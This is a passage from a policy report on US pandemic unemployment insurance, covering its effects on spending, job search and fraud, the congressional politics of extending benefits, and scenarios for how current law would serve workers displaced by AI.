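While the $600 supplement lasted, unemployed households spent more than they had before the pandemic, even though people with jobs were spending less. The unemployed households also saved part of the money, but they kept spending a large share of each new payment even after their bank balances had risen and they were no longer short of cash. People who had kept little in the bank in 2018 spent about twice as much of each dollar as people who had kept more, which suggests that spending depends on lasting habits as well as a temporary lack of cash.

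Using a model based on these results, Ganong and colleagues estimate that the supplements account for more than 20 percent of the national recovery in spending. They also calculate that a government trying to raise spending should give each unemployed household up to $2,000 before sending any money to everyone. Stimulus checks can reach people whose UI claims are stuck, an advantage that this calculation doesn't include.

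The Labor Department estimates that PUA alone kept five million people out of poverty. The Congressional Research Service's *How Did COVID-19 Unemployment Insurance Benefits Impact Consumer Spending and Employment?* cites research showing that PUA recipients were younger and poorer than other UI recipients. PUA reached a group that the permanent system mostly misses. The report also cites a finding that unemployed people without UI were more likely to have trouble affording food and housing than those with it. They may have been worse off to begin with, so benefits may not explain the whole difference.

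### Did the supplements keep people from working?

Someone who receives 150 percent of their old wage in benefits has a financial reason to delay returning to work. Ganong and colleagues looked for this effect in two ways. First, they compared the share of recipients who started a new job each week just before and just after each change in the supplement. This share rose by 0.76 percentage points when the $600 supplement ended and fell by 0.59 points when the $300 supplement began. Both changes were larger than any they found around 30 other dates when the policy stayed the same.

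However, something else could have affected job finding in the same weeks. The other method addresses this by comparing workers whose benefits changed by different percentages. A flat payment raises benefits by a larger percentage for low-paid workers. The $600 supplement tripled benefits for a worker who had been getting $300 and doubled them for one who had been getting $600. Job finding changed more among people whose benefits changed by a larger percentage, as it should have if the supplement discouraged work. This comparison implies effects about twice as large as the first method does, at about 1.4 points for the $600 supplement and 1.2 for the $300 supplement.

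These effects are real but small compared with the collapse in hiring. The weekly job-finding rate fell by about four percentage points at the start of the pandemic, and the decline began a month before the first supplements. Across both methods and both supplements, raising benefits by 10 percent lengthened unemployment by only about 0.6 to 2.2 percent, less than most earlier studies had found. Ganong and colleagues estimate that the supplements caused about 5 percent of the national shortfall in employment.

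They attribute about half of the difference from earlier research to circumstances that could recur. The supplements were temporary, and few employers were hiring, so people passed up fewer jobs by staying on benefits. They attribute the other half to conditions specific to the pandemic, including the large number of workers whose old employers called them back.

### The states that stopped early

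In the summer of 2021, employers were hiring again, and many complained they couldn't find staff. Twenty-two states ended at least the $300 supplement in June, about three months before the national deadline, and most also ended PUA and PEUC. Researchers could then directly compare these states with those that kept paying the benefits.

Coombs, Dube and colleagues (2021), in *Early Withdrawal of Pandemic Unemployment Insurance*, used bank records from Earnin, an app that gives people access to their wages before payday. They followed 18,648 users who were on UI and out of work at the end of April, in 19 of the states that ended the programs and 23 that kept them. States that kept the programs had more long-term unemployed people, who find jobs more slowly, so the researchers adjusted for how long each person had been on benefits.

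By the first week of August, ending the programs had reduced the share of the group receiving UI by 35 percentage points. The share with a job was 25.9 percent in the states that ended the programs and 21.5 percent in the others, a difference of 4.4 points. So only about one in eight people who lost benefits because of the policy had found work because of it. Averaged over everyone in the group, weekly benefits fell by $278, earnings rose by $14 and spending fell by $145, or 20 percent.

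Most of the increase in employment seems to have come from people who lost all their benefits, not just the $300 supplement. The early end of the programs raised the share with jobs by 23 percent among people who had been unemployed since February or earlier, many of whom depended on PUA or PEUC. The increase was 2 percent, too small to distinguish from zero, among people who had lost jobs in May, most of whom could keep regular UI and lost only the $300.

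The published version, Coombs, Dube and colleagues (2022), follows people until early September. By then, the effect on employment had grown to 6.8 points, but still less than a fifth of the 36.3-point drop in UI receipt. People had lost an average of $2,529 in benefits.

Holzer, Hubbard and Strain's *Did Pandemic Unemployment Benefits Increase Unemployment?* (2023) is less favorable to the benefits. It uses the government's monthly household survey and finds that ending the benefits early raised by about two-thirds the rate at which unemployed people aged 25 to 54 moved into jobs. That rate and the share of people with jobs are different measures, but the difference doesn't easily explain such a large gap between the studies.

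The household survey represents unemployed people much better than Earnin's data does, since Earnin's users mostly have low incomes and little access to credit. But the survey's monthly questions don't show who was receiving benefits, and it interviews few unemployed people in any one state, so Earnin's bank records are better evidence of what happened to people who lost UI. Ending the programs probably sent some people back to work sooner, but most of those in Coombs's group clearly didn't replace the lost income over the summer.

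### Improper payments and fraud

An improper payment is one that the government should not have made or that was for the wrong amount. The term covers underpayments, honest mistakes and payments that officials don't have enough evidence to judge proper or improper. Fraud is narrower because it means someone lied to get money. Many accounts of the pandemic programs mix the two, which makes their figures hard to compare.

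| What the figure measures | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All improper payments, including fraud | At least $191 billion | Inspector general |
| Fraud | More than $76 billion | Inspector general |
| Fraud | $100 billion to $135 billion | GAO |
| Overpayments that states identified, including fraud | $55.8 billion | GAO, from state reports |
| Fraud that states identified | $5.3 billion | GAO, from state reports |

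*Inspector General Anthony D'Esposito Testifies Before House Ways & Means* (2026) reports that, of $888 billion in benefits, about 22 percent was improper and about 9 percent was fraud. GAO estimated a fraud rate of 11 to 15 percent by examining a sample of payments, matching them against other federal records and projecting the results nationwide. The Labor Department objected that this method probably overstated fraud. GAO defended the method but acknowledged that nobody will ever know the full amount.

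The states' figure for fraud is much lower because it counts only cases they have investigated and confirmed. They must give each claimant a chance to respond, and people using stolen identities rarely do. The $5.3 billion is therefore far too low as an estimate of total fraud, but states can't use the larger figures to identify which people to pursue.

States had recovered only $6.8 billion in overpayments by the spring of 2023, including $1.2 billion lost to fraud. A 2025 audit by the inspector general found that 47 states had also waived $10.9 billion in honest overpayments, or 22 percent of those they had identified. Prosecutors had won about 1,800 convictions by March 2026, but the time limit for bringing charges has begun to run out, according to the inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026).

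Some overpayments resulted from confusion over the rules. Several states asked PUA applicants only once why the pandemic had put them out of work. In the fall of 2020, the Labor Department told states that they needed a reason for every week, so these states had to ask again. Evermore writes that states had to treat people who didn't reply as overpaid, even those who had never seen the request. So a freelancer who really had lost their income could get a bill for months of benefits.

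### Why PUA was so easy to defraud

For its first nine months, PUA let applicants self-certify that they had lost work because of the pandemic, and states couldn't require proof of earnings or of a lost job. In regular UI, employers report wages every quarter and can dispute claims. Self-employed applicants had no employer to do either, so states had nothing to check their applications against.

The flat supplement greatly increased the profit from filing a false claim. Anyone entitled to even $1 of an underlying benefit received the full $600, so a thief could file for PUA in someone else's name and collect the $600 on top of the minimum payment. States attributed 61 percent of the FPUC overpayments they identified to PUA claims.

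The overpayments that states confirmed in each program suggest how much wage records matter:

| Program | Share of benefits that states found they had overpaid |
|---|---|
| PUA | 15.3% |
| Regular UI | 7.6% |
| FPUC | 5.4% |
| PEUC | 3.5% |

States also set up PEUC in a hurry, but it had the lowest rate in the table. Its recipients had already qualified for regular UI, so states had records of their past jobs. The contrast between PEUC and PUA suggests that speed alone didn't cause PUA's problems, although all the percentages in the table leave out errors that states missed.

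The Labor Department estimates PUA's improper payment rate at 35.9 percent, made up of 17 percent in overpayments, 1.5 percent in underpayments and 17.4 percent that reviewers couldn't classify. A New York Post opinion article from May 2026 cites this rate to argue against reviving PUA for workers displaced by AI, but the unclassified payments, nearly half of the total, may have gone to the right people. The article's evidence from the states is stronger. An Illinois audit found that identity thieves had taken half of the PUA payments there, and New Jersey's labor commissioner called the program a "perfect recipe for fraud."

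Defenders reply that Congress had no better option. Millions of people had lost their income and had no payroll records, offices were closed, and demanding documents from everyone would have delayed payments to honest claimants who were already behind on rent. Evermore calls the programs "remarkably successful" and credits them with helping 53 million people. The inspector general's auditors criticized PUA's controls but also concluded that it had reached the workers Congress meant to help.

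This defense is convincing for the first weeks but weaker for the rest of 2020. Criminal groups were filing large numbers of false claims by May, and Congress didn't require documents until the end of December. By then, people had filed 81 percent of the PUA claims that states eventually approved. The Labor Department couldn't impose the requirement itself, because the law allowed self-certification.

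States could also have caught some fraud without asking honest applicants for anything more. The auditors found warning signs in 10.8 percent of PUA claims, such as a Social Security number that appeared in several states or belonged to a dead person. Computers can check for both. Yet 20 states had not run some of the data checks that federal rules required, according to an earlier inspector general's report that GAO cites. Weak controls also hurt honest claimants, because some states paused all payments while they worked out how to block fraud.

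### Which lessons apply to AI

In April 2020, 18.1 million of the 23.1 million unemployed expected to return to their old employer, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Few workers displaced by AI could expect to return, and many more of them would therefore need a new employer or occupation.

The findings on spending probably still apply, because people whose employers later recalled them spent almost the same way while unemployed as people who weren't recalled. As with regular UI, a supplement would do more to hold up spending among clerks than among professionals with savings. But a few months of extra money would only postpone the cut in spending for someone whose next job pays much less.

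The small effect on job search is a less reliable guide, because it was small partly due to recalls and weak hiring. Like longer benefits, a generous supplement could delay people's return to work by more if other employers were hiring. That risk would grow if the supplement lasted for years, as a response to a permanent fall in demand might have to, and no permanent supplement was tested in the pandemic.

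PUA is the best evidence that the government can pay freelancers, but a similar program for work lost to AI would be harder to run. In 2020 almost any sudden loss of work had a plausible connection with the pandemic. If the law required AI to be the cause, officials would struggle to verify it, as they would under a version of TAA for AI, but they would have no employer to question. PUA's weekly question about the pandemic shows that such a condition can also leave honest people owing money.

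The surge in claims would probably be much smaller than in 2020. If AI displaced 2 percent of the labor force over a year and every displaced worker applied for UI, states would get about 65,000 extra claims a week, which would raise the total by roughly a third from its level in the summer of 2026. A new program with unfamiliar rules could still overwhelm state offices.

A slower surge in claims would also weaken the case for self-certification. Even a rapid AI shock would probably unfold over months, giving states time to confirm freelancers' identities and ask for last year's tax returns before paying them. This would delay the first payment by days or weeks but prevent many of the false claims that PUA accepted.

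## Why Congress expands benefits in some crises and not in others

On March 25, 2020, the Senate passed the CARES Act 96 to 0. Four months later, the act's $600 weekly supplement to unemployment benefits lapsed, although unemployment was still above 10 percent. Anyone who lost a job to AI and used up regular benefits would depend on Congress for more help, and its past decisions give some idea of when it would act.

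### From the CARES Act to September 2021

Before the Senate voted on the CARES Act, Chuck Schumer, then the minority leader, said that senators had "packed weeks or perhaps months of legislative process into 5 days." His speech is in the Congressional Record under *Middle Class Health Benefits Tax Repeal Act of 2019* (2020), the title of an unrelated bill that the Senate rewrote as the CARES Act. Senators voted before official figures showed how bad the layoffs were. The next morning, the Labor Department reported 3.3 million new unemployment claims, nearly five times the previous record.

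The main dispute over unemployment benefits was whether anyone should get more than their old wage. Ben Sasse and three other Republican senators feared that the $600 supplement would discourage work, according to The Hill's *Senate rejects GOP attempt to change unemployment benefits in coronavirus stimulus bill*. Sasse's amendment would have capped total benefits at a worker's previous average wage, so someone who had earned $600 a week and drew $300 in regular UI would have received a $300 supplement instead of $600. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin defended the flat payment as "the only way we could ensure states could get money out quickly," according to E&E News' *Senate approves stimulus; House to vote tomorrow*.

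The amendment needed 60 votes and got 48, with 48 against. One Democrat, Joe Manchin, voted for it, and two Republicans, Susan Collins and Cory Gardner, voted against it. Four Republicans were absent, but their votes would still have left it eight short. All 48 senators who had supported the cap then voted for the bill without it. The House approved the bill by voice vote on March 27, and President Trump signed it that day.

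The agreement broke down when the supplement came up for renewal. In May, the Democratic House voted to continue the $600 until January 2021. On July 23, a senator warned that families faced "a massive cliff" because the $600 and a ban on some evictions were both about to end (Congressional Record, 2020). Senate Republicans didn't publish their own plan, starting at $200 a week, until July 27, just after the last week for which states could pay the $600. Majority Leader Mitch McConnell said that about 20 of the 53 Republican senators thought Congress had already done enough. In September, a Republican bill with a $300 supplement failed in the Senate, with 52 of the 60 votes it needed, because Democrats wanted a much larger package.

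PUA and PEUC, the programs for freelancers and for people who had used up regular UI, were due to expire in late December, which helped force a deal. On December 21, Congress voted to extend both programs and add $300 a week to benefits for 11 weeks. Trump held out for larger stimulus checks and didn't sign the bill until December 27, a day after the two programs expired.

By March 2021 Democrats held the presidency and both chambers. They extended the benefits again, through September 6, in the American Rescue Plan, the last of the three pandemic program laws listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance (UI) Benefits*. They used reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass some tax and spending bills by a simple majority, and the Senate passed the bill 50 to 49 with no Republican votes. The House had approved $400 a week, but Manchin, whose vote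 they needed, insisted on $300.

The Congressional Research Service's *Current Unemployment Insurance (UI) Benefits During Covid-19 Recession* reports that 25 states gave notice of leaving some or all of the programs early. All 25 had Republican governors, but Democrats in Washington didn't try very hard to keep the programs going either. The Biden administration said in August that it was appropriate for the $300 supplement to end, and Congress held no vote on another extension. The Century Foundation estimated that about 7.5 million people would lose all their benefits in September, several times as many as lost them when the Great Recession's emergency program ended.

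### Renewals and lapses from 2008 to 2013

Congress extended benefits for much longer in the Great Recession, but in small steps, passing a new law about every five and a half months. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Unemployment Compensation (EUC08)*, lawmakers created the EUC program in 2008 and amended the law 11 times before the program expired at the end of 2013.

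The early votes were easy, and the November 2009 expansion, which brought the maximum to 99 weeks, passed the Senate 98 to 0. But in 2010 Congress let the program lapse four times. The first lapse lasted two days, after Senator Jim Bunning blocked a short extension because it would add to the deficit. Another lasted ten days in April. The longest began in early June and went on for seven weeks, while most Republicans insisted on spending cuts elsewhere to cover the $34 billion cost. About 2.5 million people missed payments, which they later received as back pay. Democrats ended the delay on July 20 with exactly 60 votes, the day the late Robert Byrd's replacement joined the Senate.

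The fourth lapse began when the program's authorization ended on November 27 (Isaacs, Whittaker and Shelton, *Temporary Extension of Unemployment Benefits*, 2010). The lapse ended three weeks later because President Obama agreed to extend the Bush-era tax cuts for two years, including those for people with high incomes. In return, the program continued until January 3, 2012. Three more extensions passed as parts of larger tax bills.

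No such bargain was available at the end of 2013. A bipartisan budget deal that December left the benefits out. In April 2014 the Senate voted 59 to 38 to restore them for five months, with back pay, but the Republican House never voted on the bill.

### Which explanations fit

The table compares six occasions when emergency benefits were about to expire or had just expired. The unemployment rates are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

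| | Unemployment rate | Change over a year, in points | President, Senate, House | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2010 | 9.4% | −0.1 | Dem., Dem., Dem. | Renewed after seven weeks |
| December 2010 | 9.3% | −0.6 | Dem., Dem., Dem. | Renewed after three weeks |
| December 2013 | 6.7% | −1.2 | Dem., Dem., Rep. | Expired |
| July 2020 | 10.2% | +6.5 | Rep., Rep., Dem. | $600 supplement lapsed |
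| December 2020 | 6.7% | +3.1 | Rep., Rep., Dem. | Renewed, with $300 supplement |
| September 2021 | 4.7% | −3.1 | Dem., Dem., Dem. | Expired |

In December 2013 and December 2020, the unemployment rate was the same, and close to four million people had been out of work for more than six months. Congress ended expanded unemployment benefits in 2013 but renewed them in 2020. Someone who had been looking for work since the spring needed help about as much in either year. But in 2020 unemployment was far higher than a year earlier, and the pandemic was getting worse. In 2013 the rate had been falling for years, so opponents could argue that the emergency was over.

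How widely the job losses were spread probably mattered too. The 2020 shutdown eliminated 22 million jobs in two months, according to CBPP's *Historic Unemployment Programs Provided Vital Support to Workers and the Economy*, and every member of Congress had unemployed constituents. The China shock, which was slower and more concentrated, never led to an emergency program of this kind.

Party control explains less than one might expect. Extra benefits lapsed for a long stretch in 2010 and expired in 2021 while Democrats held the presidency and both chambers. They were short of 60 reliable Senate votes in 2010 and lacked the will to extend benefits in 2021. Republicans have been more willing to support extra benefits when a Republican president might be blamed for a slump, though George H. W. Bush vetoed an extension in October 1991 before giving in a month later.

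The size of the deficit alone does little to explain when Congress expands benefits. The federal deficit was about 15 percent of GDP in fiscal 2020 and about 4 percent in fiscal 2013, yet Congress spent freely in 2020. Cost became an effective objection once the sense of emergency had faded, or when the opposition could use it to bargain.

It is harder to judge whether Congress is more generous when workers aren't to blame for losing their jobs. In 2020 governments had ordered businesses to close, and Schumer spoke of people who had lost jobs "through no fault of their own." Research on public opinion generally finds more sympathy for people whose need seems outside their control. But workers laid off in 2008 weren't to blame for the financial crisis either, and Congress let their extended benefits end in 2013, when they were no more to blame than in 2009. Blamelessness may still be necessary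 for a generous response.

AI layoffs may also lead to demands for something other than benefits. In a survey experiment published in 2020, Rafael Di Tella and Dani Rodrik described factory layoffs to Americans, gave different groups different causes, and asked what the government should do. Support for financial help to the workers rose when the cause was bad management, but not when it was new technology. Technology-driven layoffs did increase support for protection from imports, although that would do little about the cause. If people respond to AI layoffs similarly, they may press Congress harder to restrict AI or trade than to raise unemployment benefits.

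Because expansions have fixed expiry dates, all these disagreements recur, and each time workers risk losing benefits. An expansion with an end date is easier to pass, because official cost estimates include only the months it covers and opponents know they will get another chance to stop it. But lawmakers choose the date before they know how long the crisis will last. In May 2020, CBO expected unemployment to average 8.6 percent in late 2021, more than a year after the $600 payments were due to stop. The actual rate was about half that, so an end date could easily have seemed too late by 2021 even if it had seemed too early in 2020.

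### Why neither crisis produced permanent reform

Congress has temporarily extended unemployment benefits in every major recession since 1958, according to TalkPoverty's *How has the pandemic impacted Unemployment Insurance?* These extensions may weaken the case for permanent reform, because lawmakers can meet the immediate need without settling who should pay for better benefits in normal times.

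Voters give politicians little reason to prepare for a crisis. In a 2009 study of natural disasters, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that voters rewarded presidents for spending on relief but not on preparedness, even though a dollar spent on preparedness prevented an estimated $15 of later damage. Politicians face a similar incentive with unemployment insurance. People who get checks in a recession give credit to the politicians who sent them, but few voters notice a better trigger for benefits or a better computer system until they lose a job.

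Yotam Margalit surveyed the same Americans several times between 2007 and 2011 and found that those who lost a job became much more supportive of welfare spending, especially if they were Republicans. The change mostly disappeared once their employment improved. Support for reform is therefore likely to be strongest while Congress is busy with emergency payments, and to fade by the time Congress can work on reform.

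The Great Recession did produce one lasting change. In 2009 Congress offered states $7 billion if they made UI easier to get, for example by counting a worker's most recent wages. Many states did so, but others never claimed their share, and some later cut the number of weeks of benefits.

The pandemic led to a more ambitious attempt. On September 20, 2021, two weeks after the emergency programs ended, Senator Ron Wyden said he would try to put permanent changes to unemployment insurance into the Democrats' $3.5 trillion reconciliation bill. He wanted to require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and to make it easier for part-time and young workers to qualify, according to Bloomberg Law's *Wyden Aims to Use Budget Bill to Mandate 26 Weeks* (2021). He had scaled the plan back from a draft he released in April.

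The timing was poor because employers were complaining about a shortage of workers and the Senate was split 50–50, so any one Democrat could block the bill. Manchin and Kyrsten Sinema wanted it to be much smaller, and UI had to compete with child care, health insurance and climate programs for the remaining money. President Biden's October outline didn't include Wyden's changes. The Congressional Research Service lists only four bills from 2021 that would have changed the permanent state programs.

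In 2024 Wyden and Mike Crapo, the senior Republican on the Finance Committee, introduced a narrower bill with six sponsors from each party, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Wyden, Crapo Lead Introduction of Bipartisan Bill to Improve Unemployment Insurance* (2024). It would have made states check claims against records of new hires and prisoners, given prosecutors ten years instead of five to pursue pandemic fraud, set standards for filing claims online and by other means, and let states forgive overpayments caused by honest mistakes. It would not have raised weekly benefits, added weeks or covered freelancers, and even this bill didn't become law. The two parties could agree that states should run the program better, but not on how much it should pay or whom it should cover.

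### Prasad's argument about moderate job loss

Monica Prasad argues in the Niskanen Center essay that "the real danger is if not enough jobs are lost because of AI." If losses were severe, Congress might find it politically easier to tax high incomes and pay for large programs. Smaller losses could ruin careers and damage communities without creating enough pressure for Congress to do either. Prasad imagines a white-collar Rust Belt, which she calls the "Hoodie Belt."

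Prasad's main example is the decline of manufacturing. The United States lost seven million manufacturing jobs between 1979 and 2019 but gained 60 million jobs overall, so the national total looked healthy. But many of the new jobs were in other places, went to other people or were worse than the old ones. She links the losses to struggling communities and political extremism.

The history of emergency benefits supports part of this argument, but it doesn't take a catastrophe to make Congress act. These are the last four times it created a new emergency extension:

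| | Unemployment rate | Rise over a year, in points | Months since the recession began |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991 | 7.0% | 0.8 | 16 |
| March 2002 | 5.7% | 1.4 | 12 |
| June 2008 | 5.6% | 1.0 | 6 |
| March 2020 | 4.4% | 0.6 | 1 |

The March 2020 figure comes from a survey taken before most of the closures, and the September 11 attacks added to the pressure on Congress in 2002. Even so, unemployment had risen by only about a percentage point in most of these cases. If AI eliminated the jobs of 2 percent of the labor force within a year and unemployment rose from 4 to 6 percent, the increase would be larger than in any row of the table. Congress would then be fairly likely to extend benefits, though the extension might come too late for people in states with 12 weeks of regular UI.

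The danger Prasad describes is greater if jobs are lost gradually. If AI displaced 15 million workers as slowly as Goldman Sachs forecasts, more people would lose their jobs than in many recessions, but there might never be a month when Congress felt it had to respond, and Extended Benefits might never turn on.

The other half of the argument, that severe losses would make large new programs possible, has less support. Congress responded to the enormous job losses of 2020 with only temporary help. The best supporting example is the Great Depression, when unemployment passed 20 percent and Congress created UI in 1935. But it did so more than five years after the stock market crash, when Democrats had huge majorities.

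### Would office workers get help sooner?

Displaced office workers might have more political influence than factory workers did. They live in nearly every congressional district, and college graduates vote at higher rates than people with less education. Nicholas Carnes has documented that very few members of Congress have ever held working-class jobs, so members are also more likely to know office workers socially.

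There is some evidence that policy favors people with higher incomes. Martin Gilens compared survey answers from 1981 to 2002 with later federal policy and found that when affluent and middle-income Americans disagreed, policy tended to follow the affluent. But the two groups agreed on most questions, and a 2017 reanalysis by Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found that the affluent got their way in only 53 percent of their disagreements with the middle class, which is too small an advantage to count on.

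Politicians have noticed AI faster than they noticed the China shock. Candidates of both parties campaigned on AI-related job losses in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), before national figures showed mass displacement.

But attention may not lead to better unemployment benefits. A professional who loses a $100,000 job might care more about health insurance or limits on AI than about a state's maximum weekly unemployment benefit. The clerks and secretaries who would most need the money have less influence than lawyers or software developers. Still, Congress can act quickly when most victims aren't affluent. It did so within weeks during the pandemic, when low-wage workers lost a disproportionate share of the jobs. The speed and scale of job losses seem to matter more than the occupations affected.

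### The parties after the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They will hold 56 Senate seats (Associated Press, *Schumer tells AP Democratic majority will start with bills on stock trading*, 2026) and more than 250 of the 435 House seats (Freking, *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare*, 2026).

Neither chamber's leaders list unemployment insurance among their first priorities. The early House agenda is to restore health insurance subsidies, reverse Medicaid cuts, undo tariffs and end the war with Iran (Rainey 2026, *Democrats Map Out Agenda Focused on Affordability*). Schumer, the incoming majority leader, also wants to raise the minimum wage. He puts AI regulation at the top of a second group of bills for later in 2027 (Rainey 2026, *Schumer Lays Out Senate Democrats' 2027 Agenda*). Reversing the Medicaid cuts would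 help some displaced workers keep health insurance, but it wouldn't replace their wages.

Job loss is also a small part of Democrats' plans for AI. *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes bills on data centers' electricity costs, independent testing of advanced models and companies' liability for harm. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) concludes that Democrats have no single mandate on AI.

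Wyden is again the main advocate of better unemployment benefits. In October he introduced a bill to expand them and support retraining, with Schumer, Michael Bennet and Elizabeth Warren as cosponsors but no Republicans (Blake 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). As the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, which handles UI, he should be able to give the bill a hearing. Blake also cites an October AP-NORC poll in which nearly 80 percent of Americans said protecting workers in the age of AI was extremely or very important, though the question didn't ask them to choose between benefits, training and limits on AI, or to pay for any of them.

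Republicans have no common position on AI job loss. Some have joined Democrats on smaller measures, such as Senator Josh Hawley's proposal with Mark Warner to make companies report AI layoffs. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) reports that many recent bills on displacement center on training, and Prasad sees growing bipartisan consensus on apprenticeships. The conservative New York Post article that opposes reviving PUA argues that low unemployment and uncertainty about AI call for "policymaking humility," and that Congress should reorganize existing programs.

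The White House mostly denies that there is a problem. Trump said in September that AI would create "millions and millions" of jobs, according to Tech Times UK's *Trump Says AI Will Create 'Millions and Millions' of Jobs* (2026). After the weak November jobs report, his economic adviser Kevin Hassett told reporters that the labor market was "really, really hot," with almost a million more job openings than unemployed people, according to a transcript in Christopher's *Kevin Hassett Riffs On Disastrous Jobs Report 12-04-2026* (2026). The DNC blamed the same report on Trump's agenda in *Job Market Sheds Thousands of Jobs* (2026). But the administration has not ignored the issue entirely. In June, Trump was preparing to host the heads of leading AI firms, and policymakers were considering government stakes in such companies as one answer to job losses, according to Garekar's *AI job losses,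 the scramble for answers in America* (2026).

Most Senate bills will need at least four Republican votes. Democrats could pass changes to UI through reconciliation without Republican votes, as they did in 2021, but Trump could veto the result. On election night, he posted a picture of a hat that read "VETO." To override a veto, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and more than 30 Republican House members. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at Raymond James, thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition to AI regulation, and says Democrats could also attach measures to bills that Congress has to pass every year.

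A temporary extension of unemployment benefits would probably face less resistance than AI regulation or Wyden's bill. Republican presidents signed all four emergency extensions in the table above, two of them while Democrats controlled both chambers. Trump signed the largest in history. But he signed it when a virus was causing the layoffs, and supporting an extension for AI layoffs would mean admitting that a technology he has promoted was putting people out of work.

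## Three AI job-loss scenarios run through current law

Until Congress voted for more, people who lost work to AI would have only the benefits already in law. How much those would help depends on the kind of job loss. Consider three hypothetical shocks:

- **National wave:** layoffs raise unemployment from 4 to 8 percent within a year, adding about 6.8 million unemployed people.
- **Occupational shock:** AI displaces 3 million workers in a few occupations, such as office clerks and customer service agents, and many are out of work for more than a year.
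- **Hiring collapse:** employers lay off few people but stop taking on beginners, so a million would-be entrants go a year without a first job.

### The share of lost pay that UI replaces

A rough estimate for the first year after a layoff needs three inputs:

share of lost pay replaced = recipiency rate × replacement rate × share of the jobless period covered

The recipiency rate here is the share of displaced workers who collect any UI. The usual national rate, a quarter to a third, would be wrong here because it counts people who never had a job to lose among the unemployed. It also doesn't count people whose benefits have run out as recipients, so the third input would subtract them a second time.

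In the middle case for the national wave, half of displaced workers collect UI, which pays them 40 percent of their old pay for 20 of the 40 weeks they are out of work. UI then replaces 10 percent of lost pay (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). The other two scenarios assume people are out of work for all 52 weeks.

| | Low-benefit state | Middle case | High-benefit state |
|---|---|---|---|
| National wave | 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 2% | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10% | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.65 = 23% |
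| Occupational shock | 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.23 = 2% | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.42 = 10% | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20% |
| Hiring collapse | 0 | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.3% | 0.15 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 2% |

These scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts. The low-benefit state pays unemployment benefits for up to 12 weeks and the high-benefit state for up to 26. A larger share of the unemployed receive benefits in the occupational shock because most workers who lose their jobs in it would have steady work histories. In the hiring collapse, the few who receive benefits have lost a part-time or summer job, so their benefits are small compared with the salary they expected to earn.

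Because the inputs are multiplied together, raising one doesn't help much if the others stay low. In the national wave, extending benefits from 12 to 26 weeks in the low-benefit state would raise the share replaced from 2 to 5 percent. Raising recipiency from 0.3 to 0.7 instead would have about the same effect. Doing both would raise the share to 11 percent, still half the figure for the high-benefit state, because the weekly payment would remain low.

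### A national wave of layoffs

AI could cause a sudden wave of job losses by making a recession worse. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of a recession. Employers that have put off replacing staff with AI may do so all at once when sales fall.

If each displaced worker had earned $1,000 a week, the 6.8 million would lose $272 billion in pay over 40 weeks. UI would replace $27 billion of that in the middle case. That is a large sum for the states, which paid $34.4 billion in regular benefits in 2025. States with empty trust funds would have to borrow. If all 6.8 million applied, state offices would get at least 130,000 extra claims a week, raising the weekly total about two-thirds above its level in the summer of 2026. Some offices would fall behind, though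 probably not as badly as in 2020.

Extended Benefits (EB) would turn on in most of the 13 jurisdictions that use the total unemployment rate as a trigger, but late. If unemployment rose steadily from January to December, the three-month average rate would first pass 6.5 percent in September, and payments would start around November. A worker laid off in early January would use up 26 weeks of regular benefits in July, then go about four months without benefits.

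Most other states would probably pay no EB. In the earlier example of a state with a labor force of one million, a rise of four percentage points adds 40,000 unemployed people. If half of them drew UI, the insured rate would reach only 3.3 percent, below the 5 percent needed to trigger EB. To reach that threshold, at least 35,000 of the 40,000 would have to draw benefits at the same time. That is unlikely, since California's insured rate was below 5 percent in 2012 even with total unemployment above 10 percent.

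SNAP would reach some of these households once UI ended, mainly those without a second earner. The Urban Institute estimates that 1.8 million households with a job loss would get SNAP in a downturn as deep as the Great Recession, which implies that most households with a job loss would not. With national unemployment at 8 percent, few counties would reach the 10 percent needed to waive SNAP's three-month limit. Many more would reach the 8 percent at which states can waive Medicaid's work requirement.

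After 18 months, people laid off at the start would have used up regular UI and any EB. A couple with a ten-year-old and no earnings could still get up to $808 a month in SNAP. A single 45-year-old who couldn't find work would normally have lost SNAP about nine months earlier. In a state that had expanded Medicaid, that person might still have health coverage, depending on the county.

### Three million people from a few occupations

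The occupational shock would be easier for state offices to handle. Even if all 3 million people applied within a year, claims would rise by less than a third, and many of those claims would be simple, with one employer and a clear layoff date. The program would therefore do fairly well on speed, and also on coverage, because most displaced workers would qualify.

UI would do worst at covering long spells of unemployment. A clerk who earned $40,000 a year and stayed out of work for 18 months would lose $60,000 in pay. UI would replace $10,000 of it in Washington, or 17 percent, and $3,300 in Florida, or less than 6 percent. For the whole group, the middle-case estimate of the share of lost pay replaced falls from 10 percent in the first year to 7 percent over 18 months, because nearly all the payments come in the first six months.

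Finding a new job was already getting harder in 2026 for the kind of worker this scenario describes. *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (Borovičková and Macaluso, 2026) reports that job-finding rates had fallen most among people with stable employment histories, and more in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that the share of job seekers out of work for at least six months was above its pre-pandemic level in most age and education groups. College graduates were still less likely than others to be among these long-term job seekers, but the gap was shrinking.

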